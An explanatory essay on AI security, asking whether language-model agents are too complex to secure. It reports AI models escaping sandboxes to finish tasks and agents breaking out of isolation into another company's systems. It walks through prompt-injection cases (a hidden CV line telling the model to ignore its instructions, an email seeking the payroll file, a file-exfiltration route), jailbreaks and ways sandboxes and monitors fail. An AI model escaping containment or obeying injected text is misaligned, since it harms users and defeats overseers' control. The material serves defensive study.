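# Are AI Systems Too Complex to Secure?

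## The belief, the usual reply, and what "secure" means

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on systems built around machine-learning models. It covers older systems, such as spam filters and face recognition, but most of the current argument concerns language models and the products companies build on them. Many people believe these products have become too complex to secure. Security vendors and government agencies usually reply that AI brings new risks, chiefly prompt injection and manipulated data, but that organisations can manage them by adapting their existing security practices.

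### An assistant that answers email

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. In a commercial product, the prompt usually comes from several sources. The company that runs the product (the operator) writes standing instructions, the user adds a request, and the software around the model may paste in documents or web pages.

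On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is a function, such as "search these files" or "send this message", that the surrounding software runs when the model's output includes a request for it. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act.

Suppose the office manager of a small building firm uses such an agent to handle her inbox. It has one tool for opening messages, one for searching and editing the firm's shared files, and one for sending mail. She asks it to answer any suppliers who wrote overnight. The software puts the operator's instructions, her request and a description of the tools into a prompt, and the model outputs a request to open the new messages. The software opens them and adds their text to the prompt. One supplier asks when the firm will pay an invoice, so the model requests a file search, receives the result, writes a reply and requests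 that the software send it.

Someone outside the firm wrote the supplier's message, but its words went into the same prompt as the manager's. Security people call text or data that an outsider could have written or altered untrusted content. If the message had included a line telling the assistant to forward the payroll file, and the model had acted on it, that would have been prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction, though neither its operator nor its user gave that instruction. Tools make this serious because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), made this point in a talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

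### Some terms from ordinary security

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The assistant could have a conventional one, such as an unpatched mail server, or one specific to AI, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in an email. A control is any measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful, such as a permission check or a backup.

In its public glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the building firm, these now include every incoming message, because the text of each one reaches the model. Kenniston, a Dell security specialist, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the running model, its training data and the management of identities also add to the attack surface. He added that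 every new application has a new attack surface, so this kind of growth is not unique to AI. NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures.

On the standard view, the measures are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) set out the scheme the US government has since used to sort its own systems by how much harm losing each of the three would do. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see information. The assistant would breach it by mailing the payroll file to a stranger. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. The assistant would violate it by following an injected instruction to replace a supplier's bank account number in the shared files.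 Availability means that people can get at their information and systems when they need them. The manager would lose it if the assistant locked her out of the files in the week wages are due.

### The belief in print

The claim that "AI systems are too complex to secure" appears in print mostly in pieces that go on to deny it. Dell (2025) listed it as the first of four myths in a brief for customers, without naming anyone who believes it or explaining which kind of complexity is supposed to cause the problem. Jamie Humphrey, who runs Dell's infrastructure business in Australia and New Zealand, came closer to giving a reason in *Debunking 4 AI security myths*. In his account of the misconception, people conclude that AI systems are too complex to secure because the attack surface grows and attackers can exploit unprotected systems to manipulate outcomes or gain privileges. This reasoning is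 based on how exposed the systems are and has little to do with complexity itself.

Some security specialists make similarly strong claims themselves. Ben Hanson, a field chief technology officer at the security company Zenity, told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that "if you don't govern agency, you can't secure agents," and added that nobody knows how to govern agency. According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Hanson compared privilege to a volume knob and agency to a mixing board with eight sliders, including trust, context, intent and authority. This is properly a complexity argument, because the difficulty lies in how many things someone must control at once.

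Steve Gibson, of the podcast *Security Now*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to the summary of his argument that accompanies TWiT.tv's *Can AI Ever Be Secure?* (2026), some failures are inevitable because a language model processes instructions and outside data as one stream of tokens. A fairly simple system could have the same flaw.

A weaker and more common claim is that organisations cannot secure AI with the tools they already own. Dave Vellante, chief analyst at theCUBE Research, wrote that an "AI factory" (the industry's name for the data-centre equipment and software that run AI) "cannot be secured using legacy approaches". SiliconANGLE quoted him in a feature about work by Dell and Intel, so the claim also benefits companies that sell new equipment.

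It is hard to say how many people hold the belief. The closest figure comes from a survey by the security company Aikido, in which 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects over the previous year. ITPro's headline, *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects*, overstates this, because the figure also covers projects that were restricted but not halted. Aikido said the main problem was that software was changing faster than security teams could test it. The survey shows that worry is common among the firms polled, but not that they blame complexity.

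### The reply

Dell's best-known version of the reply is an interview in which Max Robidoux, from its marketing team, asked Chris Cicotte, a senior cybersecurity consultant at the company, whether AI systems were becoming too complex to secure effectively. In Dell's *Securing AI*, Cicotte calls this a misconception. He says AI introduces risks "like prompt injection and data manipulation", but "these challenges are manageable with the right approach". The interview belongs to the campaign on Dell's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* (2025) page.

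Cicotte thinks companies should start with the security controls they already have. He describes AI as another business workload with some unusual characteristics. Identity and access management (deciding who may do what), network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest) and endpoint protection on laptops and servers all remain essential. Companies then adapt these controls to protect training data and handle inputs crafted to mislead a model.

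The interview also works through an attack. An airline's customers cannot reach their frequent-flyer miles, and its chatbot's logs show database errors. Cicotte diagnoses "a prompt or an SQL injection attack" (SQL is the language programs use to query databases). He would take the chatbot offline, search the logs for unauthorised access and restore the data from the latest clean backup. For the future, he recommends safer database queries, least privilege (giving each component only the permissions it needs) and a filter in front of the web application. Roughly half of this advice is about what to do after an attack has succeeded.

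Dell has a commercial interest in the answer. Its 2025 brief ends with a list of Dell products and services, from backup systems to security consulting, and warns that outdated PCs are a risk shortly before recommending Dell's new ones. Dell's message has also varied. Its *Practical Steps For Securing Agentic AI* promotes a foundation that suits AI's demands "rather than retrofitting yesterday's platforms", and on 28 September 2026 Dell published a post titled "A New Era of AI Agents Demands a New Security Model". Dell's commercial interest does not make the reply false, and organisations with nothing comparable to sell have also made it.

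One of them is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (August 2023), CISA staff members Lai and Spring argued that the mystique around AI hides the fact that "AI is a type of software system." They concluded that AI makers should follow the practices the security community already expects of software makers, from design through testing to the product's retirement. CISA uses "secure by design" to mean building a product so that it "reasonably protects" against malicious access, and treating customers' security as a core business requirement. Two months later CISA (2023) and its partner agencies extended their joint guidance on secure design to manufacturers of AI systems.

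Despite the slogan, Lai and Spring accept that problems specific to AI, such as an altered input that makes a car misread the road, will remain after a developer has done all the standard work. They argue that such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can get the same result by breaking into the computer it runs on. This argument applies only partly to the email assistant. A thief who can take over the firm's mail server does not need to trick the model, but most people who can email the firm cannot take over its server.

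Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, framed the reply as a matter of management. In *CISO Edge*, Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025) write that "Most AI cybersecurity risks do not need a new set of controls", which leaves room for some that do. They think separate governance for AI security helps set up the basics but then gets in the way, so chief information security officers should extend their existing governance and keep AI-specific procedures to a minimum. SecurityInfoWatch's *4 AI Security Lessons From the Front Lines of Cybersecurity* makes a similar case to the security trade, arguing that AI adds new interfaces and behaviours to an old foundation.

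### The case against relying on existing controls

Malcolm Harkins is the chief security and trust officer of HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, so he has a commercial interest of his own. In *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI*, written for the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, Harkins (2024) grants that firewalls, encryption and access control remain essential as a first line of defence. But he argues that they protect the infrastructure and leave the model exposed. Encryption, for example, keeps training data from being read or altered in storage or transit, but cannot show whether the data was sound in the first place. This leaves an opening for data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Intrusion detection also tends to miss a slightly altered image that makes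 a security camera's software mistake an intruder for a harmless object. An attacker may also steal a model's workings by sending it a long series of ordinary-looking queries.

Harkins's examples come mostly from image recognition and other predictive systems. Techzine's *Why traditional security can't protect your enterprise against AI threats* applies the same reasoning to assistants. Conventional tools look for malicious code and suspicious network traffic. They weren't designed to search the wording of a normal-looking email for instructions aimed at a model. At the building firm, the supplier's message could pass every virus scan and still contain the line about the payroll file.

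Harkins reports a counterargument from security leaders, who give threats to AI a low priority because they rarely see attacks on it. He told ReversingLabs, another security company, that a firm without monitoring built for AI models would have no way of knowing an attack had taken place. That is a fair reason to distrust low counts, but it doesn't show that the true count is high.

Harkins and Cicotte agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both would keep the old controls, say that the current versions don't fully cover the risks AI adds, and want companies to monitor their models' output. Harkins thinks the gap calls for new tools alongside the old ones, while Cicotte expects adapting the old ones to close most of it.

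### Three meanings of "secure"

Part of the remaining distance comes from the word "secure", which people in this debate use in at least three ways.

In the strictest sense, a system is secure when no attack can succeed. The email assistant would be secure in this sense only if no message, however worded, could make it do something that neither the operator nor the manager wanted. Dell's *Navigating the AI Revolution* states that "no system can be 100% secured". Gibson's claim that some failures are inevitable is also about this standard, as is Fogel's description of prompt injection as unsolved. Fogel bases that description on the model's lack of any reliable internal mechanism for ranking the operator's instructions above the text of an email.

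A looser use of "secure" requires only that attacks rarely succeed. Ivor Buckley, a Dell technology chief in Ireland, seems to fit this use in saying that organisations can make themselves "a harder target" (*Debunking 4 AI security myths*). Humphrey's guardrails, which "reduce the risk" of prompt injection, also meet this looser standard. "Rarely" means little without the number of attempts an attacker may make. If each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of fooling the assistant, someone who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an attacker who learns from the failures will do better.

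In the third use, "secure" means that some attacks may succeed but the harm they do is tolerable. This is close to the official sense of the word. NIST defines adequate security as protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm" that would follow from loss, misuse or unauthorised access, a definition the assurance body HITRUST reproduces in its *Glossary of Terms*. If the building firm stops the assistant from sending email and has the manager send each message herself, an injected instruction may produce a strange draft, which she can delete. If the assistant can still send email, even one successful attack in ten thousand may be too many if it leaks the payroll file. Tolerance also depends on which of the three aims is at stake, because a backup can restore a file that an attacker has changed or deleted but can't make a file confidential again after a stranger has read it.

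Several of the published statements no longer conflict once these meanings of "secure" are separated. Harkins says that traditional controls do not *stop* attacks on AI, and Cicotte says that the risks are *manageable*. They could both be right about the same email assistant, if a clever message can always fool it but the damage is always small. Fogel took both positions in one talk, calling prompt injection unsolved and then urging organisations to move beyond prevention and constrain what a misled agent can do.

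A real disagreement remains about tolerable harm. Cicotte relies on restricted privileges to limit the damage. Hanson denies that restricting an agent's privileges amounts to governing it, and Infosecurity Magazine reports Fogel's warning that familiar limits can fail when applied to agents. In some attacks, the list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed.

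## Does complexity by itself make a system impossible to secure?

Hanson's mixing board and Gibson's single stream of tokens are reasons to doubt particular products. The more general argument, that AI is too complex for anyone to secure, rarely appears in full. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can fully specify, inspect or test the behaviour of a large language model.
2. A system is secure only if each of its parts behaves predictably.
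3. So nobody can secure a system that contains a large language model.

The conclusion follows from the premises if a part that nobody can check counts as unpredictable. Premise 1 is close to the truth. Almost every computer in use is a counterexample to premise 2, even though the premise sounds like common sense.

### Four things people call complexity

In this debate, "complexity" can refer to a system's size, its opacity, the range of inputs it accepts, or the interactions between its components. Only some of these are properties of the model itself, and they call for different remedies.

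Size is the number of parts in a system. A large language model has billions of numerical settings (its parameters), and a modern operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. Size makes a system slower to check and creates more places where mistakes can go unnoticed. Engineers have long coped with this by dividing a program into pieces and checking each one separately.

Opacity means that inspecting a component does not reveal what it will do. An auditor can find the lines in the building firm's payment software that decide whether a payment goes out, but nobody can yet identify the parameters that determine whether the email assistant will follow instructions in a stranger's message. Developers can train a model never to do something, but as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the resulting guarantee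 is statistical. The probability that it holds changes with the input and its context.

Testing can't cover the range of inputs a model accepts. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A mail server also accepts an astronomical number of messages, but it stores and passes on nearly all of them in the same way, so its makers can learn a lot about the rest from a few tests. A few tests reveal less about a model, because any word can change its output. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can also use search and optimisation techniques, rather than random guessing, to find inputs that look harmless and still make the model break a rule.

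Interactions are the ways components affect one another. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the different inputs to each call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure caused by an interaction in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer. Anthropic ran the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), with a filter that let it contact only approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files, through that service, to an attacker's account. The filter checked only whether the destination was approved, so the files got out even though the virtual machine's isolation held. Anthropic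 then changed the filter to also check whose credentials a request carries.

A company that buys a model can do little about its size, opacity or range of inputs, but the model's interactions depend largely on what the company connects it to.

### Complexity in older security writing

The idea that complexity is bad for security is much older than language models. In *A Plea for Simplicity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) called complexity the worst enemy of security. He argued that testers can check that a product does what it should, but people buy a security product for what it prevents, and passing tests doesn't show that an attack nobody tried would fail. (He also wrote that no amount of beta testing can uncover a security flaw, which is too strong, since testers do find some.) Because testing is not enough, evaluators have to rely on analysis, which gets harder with every option,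 function, interface and interaction that a system's makers add.

The essay's text supports a weaker claim than its subtitle, "You can't secure what you don't understand", which is close to the argument from complexity. Schneier predicted that security would get worse as systems grew more complex, and said people could either knowingly accept this or slow down and simplify. Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, restated the principle as a comparison, saying that complex systems are easier to attack and harder to secure than simpler ones. This comparison does not set a level of complexity at which security becomes impossible.

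Language models make one part of Schneier's 1999 essay look optimistic. He complained that almost no one does a proper analysis because it takes so much time and money. That implies a determined buyer could get one, but nobody can currently buy a complete analysis of a large model.

Large systems were already known to be hard to secure in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (excerpted in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). They report that penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems had all ended with users obtaining information they had no right to, and that nobody had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without flaws. They link this difficulty to the negative nature of the requirement, which is to prevent *all* unauthorised actions.

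If "secure" means that no attack can succeed, the argument from complexity isn't specific to AI, because the computers of 1975 already failed to meet that standard.

Saltzer and Schroeder responded by asking for simplicity in the mechanisms that protect a system. Their principle of economy of mechanism is to keep a design as small and simple as possible. They thought this deserved emphasis for protection mechanisms because people don't notice a mistake that opens an unwanted way in during normal use. Someone has to find it by methods such as reading the software line by line, which only works if there isn't much to read. Their glossary also defines *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The definition does not require the borrowed program to be small or well understood.

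### Running programs that nobody trusts

An ordinary laptop does something similar. It runs programs from dozens of companies, and the maker of its operating system has inspected few of those programs. A game may be full of bugs or contain code written to steal files. But it can only open a file through the operating system, which checks whether it has permission. If that check works and the game has no permission to read the user's tax records, the game can't read them, whatever its code does.

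Security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and elsewhere want developers to treat language models in the same way. Their position paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised), proposes that developers enforce security outside the model, without assuming that the model behaves well or resists manipulation. The paper analyzes eleven real attacks, but its proposal depends on three older ideas.

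The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. These parts are called "trusted" because security depends on them, whether or not they deserve the trust. For an agent, the researchers include the operating system, the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact), the policy that lists what the agent may do, and the *reference monitor*. The reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against the policy and allows or refuses it. *Complete mediation* means that no request can bypass this check. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

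Suppose the building firm puts a monitor between the model and its email tool. The policy lets the assistant write only to addresses on the firm's supplier list and forbids it to attach anything from the payroll folder. A hostile message arrives, and the model's output includes a request to send the payroll file to a stranger. The monitor blocks the request because it breaks both rules. It would do so whether the request resulted from an attacker's words, a mistake or a quirk of training. Under the researchers' definition, no security violation has taken place, because the monitor blocked the action before it happened.

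A more accurate version of Premise 2 would therefore be that a system is secure only if its *trusted computing base* works correctly. The conclusion then follows only for systems whose designers put the model inside that base.

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many systems built on AI, the model is a central part of the trusted computing base, the components that a system's security depends on. If a firm protects its payroll file only by telling its AI assistant in the prompt to keep payroll private, the file's security depends on the model following that instruction. The researchers compare this with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program. Other protections build on the bit because it works every time, and the researchers ask whether anyone could build them on a bit that worked only with some probability.

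Other designs keep the model out of the trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, also excludes the agent's application code. The remaining trusted base is still substantial and includes a kernel, three adapters, a monitoring subsystem and the cryptography. In a simpler example from Anthropic, if passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox, nothing the agent does there can leak them, whether or not anyone understands the model.

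However, even a well-engineered monitor can block only what its policy forbids, and the policy must permit some actions for the assistant to be useful. If the assistant may write to suppliers, an injected message could still lead it to tell a supplier, falsely, that the firm has already paid. The firm still depends on the model to use its permitted actions safely. An external monitor therefore helps most where designers can limit the assistant to a few actions that can do little harm.

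### One model in two settings

Products built on the same model vary greatly in how much harm those actions can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and identifies seven dimensions along which designers can give an agent more freedom. The table applies them to a simple chatbot and the building firm's assistant.

| Dimension | Chatbot without tools | Email assistant |
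|---|---|---|
| Source of input | The user | The user, and anyone who emails the firm |
| Sensitive data | None | The firm's mail and shared files |
| Workflow | Question, then answer | The model chooses each next step |
| Actions | Text only | Reads and edits files, sends mail |
| Memory | None | The current task |
| Tools | None | Three, all chosen by the firm |
| User interface | Text | Text |

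Both products could use the same model, so its size, its opacity and the range of text it can process would be the same in each. The products differ in whose text reaches the model and what happens as a result of its output.

Kim and colleagues find a single attack path in the simple chatbot, from the user's input to the model's output. Someone who fools the chatbot mostly gets bad text on their own screen. That text could still do harm by giving dangerous advice or revealing the operator's instructions, but the chatbot has no payroll file to send. By contrast, a stranger who fools the email assistant can use the manager's permissions.

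The two products are not equally hard to secure, as they would be if only the model's complexity mattered. Most of the difference comes from interactions, which the firm can change. For example, the earlier remedy of having the manager send each message herself requires no change to the model. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security. Here, the extra security would require the manager to read every reply, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

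The assistant in the table is also far from the most flexible design possible. An agent that remembers information between tasks and picks its own tools from the internet would have more freedom and give attackers more ways in. Even a chatbot's position in the table can change without the addition of a tool. Kim and colleagues count a richer user interface, such as one that previews images from the web, as a source of new attack paths.

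### Why agents fit the classical design badly

Moving the model out of the trusted computing base shifts much of the difficulty to the policy and the monitor. Operating system designers have had decades to develop both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that agents don't fit this arrangement naturally, partly because nobody knows in advance what an agent's job will be.

A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and the user can read the list before installing the app. The permissions an agent needs depend on the latest request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service programmers use to track their work, saying that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access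 to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read other issues that this one refers to.

Something has to work out the new permissions when the prompt already contains text from the page, some of which an outsider may have written. Wiping the prompt would be secure, but the agent would lose the context it had built up. The researchers have no settled answer, but they hope for policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges.

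Policies for agents also tend to start as ordinary language. The manager might tell the assistant to deal with routine supplier questions and not to share anything sensitive. But a reference monitor needs rules it can apply mechanically to actions such as "send" and "attach". The firm's bank account number, for example, appears on every invoice it issues, so it's unclear whether the number counts as sensitive, and the answer may depend on who is asking.

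*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a translation as correct if the written instructions and the formal policy give the same verdict on every action in every state the system can reach. A well-built policy program always returns a verdict, but the manager's instructions often don't provide one because she never thought about the case. Nobody can check directly that the two agree, and according to the paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model without validating the result. A monitor could therefore perfectly enforce a policy that doesn't match the instructions.

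A second model could act as the monitor and read the manager's instructions as written, but this would put a model back inside the trusted computing base, and the original argument from complexity would apply again. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. The calculation about a hundred hostile emails holds here too. An attacker can also write text that fools both models at once.

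Modern cryptography also depends on probability, but cryptographers can tie the chance of a successful attack to a mathematical problem they have good reason to think is hard. The problem with relying on a language model's judgement is that nobody has a comparable bound for it. A second model may still make attacks rarer, which improves security in the looser sense, but it can't give the guarantee that a reference monitor is supposed to provide.

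The remaining mismatch is about where to put the check. A conventional computer has layers, and each layer can enforce rules that suit the information available there. The operating system controls which folders a browser can write to. The browser controls which websites receive which cookies (small files that keep a user logged in), because the operating system doesn't have the information to do so. An agent turns a broad request into low-level actions with no such layers in between. The policy concerns payments or private files, but the monitor may receive only clicks and keystrokes. Security researchers call this a *semantic gap*. For example, a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen can't distinguish a harmless click from a payment.

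Christodorescu and colleagues describe a partial fix called ceLLMate, which applies rules to the messages between the browser and a website. At that level, a payment can be recognised regardless of which clicks produced it. An agent that also has a command line and several online services needs equivalent checks for each of them, and a single unchecked route breaks complete mediation. Anthropic's filter had this kind of gap because it checked addresses when it needed a rule about accounts.

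Checking every request separately may not be enough, even if the monitor never makes a mistake. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent divides up capacity on a 5G mobile network. The agent lowers the priority of the public-safety service a little at a time. Each change passes the local check, but together they make the service miss a required recovery deadline. At the building firm, a curious supplier could ask a string of innocent-looking questions whose answers together reveal what the firm pays a competitor. To catch this, the monitor would need a record of past actions and a rule about the whole sequence. Lotfi and Karim report that some recent systems can enforce hand-written rules of this kind, but that the usual guards look at each action on its own.

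These difficulties don't prove that agents are impossible to secure, and they lessen as an agent's job gets narrower. An assistant that only answers questions about unpaid invoices needs a short policy that rarely changes, and its designers can give it one tool that looks up an invoice's status instead of general access to files. The policy problem remains unsolved for agents that will attempt whatever their users ask.

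### A capable model and a complicated boundary

The most serious objection to the systems approach is that reference monitors may fail in practice, even if its claims about them hold in principle. The trusted computing base is itself a large piece of software with undiscovered flaws. The untrusted game on the laptop didn't devise new ways to get past the operating system as it ran, but a model that is good at finding software flaws might do so, either because an attacker's text directs it to or because the boundary keeps it from completing its task.

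There is some evidence that AI models get around restrictions. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It also finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting past restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during internal evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them.

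The strength of the boundary matters a great deal, and reports on it differ. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the filter it had built itself failed. It attributes the difference to the years that skilled attackers have spent testing the older software. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relayed a report from someone who tried GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The tester blamed the size of the attack surface, which even an ordinary feature such as a display increases. These findings are compatible because Anthropic was describing how its products had fared in use, and software that holds up in use may still fail against a model directed to break it. Schneier's 1999 argument about complexity applies directly to the boundary,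 whatever it implies about the model.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July incident exposed incomplete applications of the classical principles and does not establish that containment is inherently ineffective. It then gives three advantages of an explicit policy over reliance on the model's behaviour. People can interpret the policy by pointing to the rule that allowed or refused an action. They can analyse it by checking the rules and the enforcement software against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten it without allowing anything it used to refuse, as long as the new policy permits only some of the actions that the old one permitted. Retraining a model to refuse one more thing does not guarantee that it will still refuse everything it refused before.

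The researchers themselves say that tightening the policy has this last advantage only if the policy's meaning stays fixed and its enforcement is correct, and the objection is that enforcement may not be correct. If the agent can get around the monitor, a stricter rule in the monitor excludes nothing. Tightening can still help indirectly, by leaving the agent fewer parts of the system to probe. The email assistant, which can only request three functions, has far fewer parts to probe than an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

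The reply also doesn't settle whether a boundary simple enough to analyse can contain an agent flexible enough to be useful. A policy that forbids everything is easy to interpret and analyse, but useless. The researchers recommend small, purpose-built enforcement software, and admit that validation is particularly difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. They also consider it an open problem to write policies that allow legitimate work, block harmful actions and adapt safely as the agent's needs change. Their paper argues for building such systems, but doesn't demonstrate one that can contain a highly capable model while letting the agent do its normal work.

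## Prompt injection and how it differs from SQL injection

Designers put boundaries around a language model partly because a stranger's text can steer it. This weakness comes from how applications assemble prompts. It closely resembles SQL injection, an older flaw that web developers know how to remove, and the resemblance has misled people about how to fix prompt injection.

### How instructions and data end up in one prompt

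David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, uses the example of a tool that helps recruiters assess job applications. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the piece on 8 December 2025. A tool like this would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a standing instruction that asks the model to score whether a CV meets the recruiter's requirements.
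2. When a candidate applies, the software extracts the text from the CV.
3. The software joins the instruction and the CV into one long piece of text.
4. It splits that text into tokens and replaces each token with a number.
5. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

By the last step, the instruction and the CV are next to each other in one sequence of tokens, any of which can affect the answer. The developer can put a label between them, such as "the CV starts here", but the label is also made of tokens, so how well it works depends on the model's training.

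Suppose a candidate adds a line to their CV in white text on a white background, telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may follow it. David C defines the vulnerability as developers mixing their own instructions with untrusted content, then treating the model's answer as if a robust boundary had separated the two.

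### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on his blog on 12 September 2022. His post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), responded to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and got the same result.

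This is direct injection, because the attacker types the hostile text into the product. The same thing soon happened publicly to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. People quickly got it to reveal its standing instructions and post absurd threats.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system puts the instruction in material the model will read later. The CV and the supplier's email to the building firm are both examples. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the victim is the person who asks for help, and they may never see the injected text.

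Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules. The person doing it is usually a user who wants something the model's maker has trained it to refuse. In the well-known "DAN" example, ChatGPT users got around its content restrictions through role-play. Reddy and Gujral list this as a prompt injection, and the terms overlap, because a stranger's email can use the same wording tricks. But the harm is different. An office manager who jailbreaks her own assistant gains no access to files she couldn't already open, whereas a stranger who injects instructions through an email can use her access.

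### SQL injection and its fix

SQL injection also starts with software that joins a developer's commands to somebody else's text. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and displays an account balance. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* uses a query of this kind. A careless developer pastes the name straight into the command, so a customer called Smith produces this:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

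The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien produces this:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'`

The apostrophe in O'Brien now ends the name after the letter O. The database tries to read the rest as SQL, fails and reports a syntax error. An attacker would deliberately enter an apostrophe and follow it with working SQL, such as a condition that is true of every customer. The website would then retrieve everybody's balance.

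A parameterised query, which OWASP also calls a prepared statement, has a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The developer defines the whole command first, and the application supplies the name separately. The name can no longer change the command, because the database only compares it with the names in the table. O'Brien gets a balance, and the attacker gets nothing because no customer's name matches the SQL the attacker typed. According to OWASP, when developers write queries this way, the database will always distinguish code from data, whatever a user types.

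Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP recommends choosing those names from a permitted list. Developers also have to use the queries. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and that the flaw is now rare in websites, while OWASP still calls it very common. Both agree that parameterised queries work where developers adopt them.

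### Why prompts have no equivalent

In his 2022 post, Willison hoped for a similar solution, in which a developer would send the model an instruction and, separately, named blocks of data that it would treat differently. One OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, as a reader pointed out, but instructions hidden in the data still worked on it. Separating the inputs helps little if the model then processes both in the same way. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a structured format, but someone soon found an attack that appeared to get past that too. A few days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current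 design of language models.

According to David C, the fix for SQL injection works because it enforces a real difference in how a database processes commands and values. Fixes for several other old vulnerabilities do the same. For example, some ARM processors tag areas of memory by purpose so that a program can't misuse one as another. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only uses a prompt to predict the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks somewhat harder, but David C argues that they try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

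He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Elsewhere in the piece he writes, without the "may," that the risk can't be mitigated. The cautious version is better supported, because a model that predicts tokens can still learn to ignore a stranger's instructions most of the time. Nothing guarantees that it will, whereas a parameterised query comes with a guarantee. The argument is also about current models, and leaves open whether someone could design a model that processes trusted and untrusted text separately.

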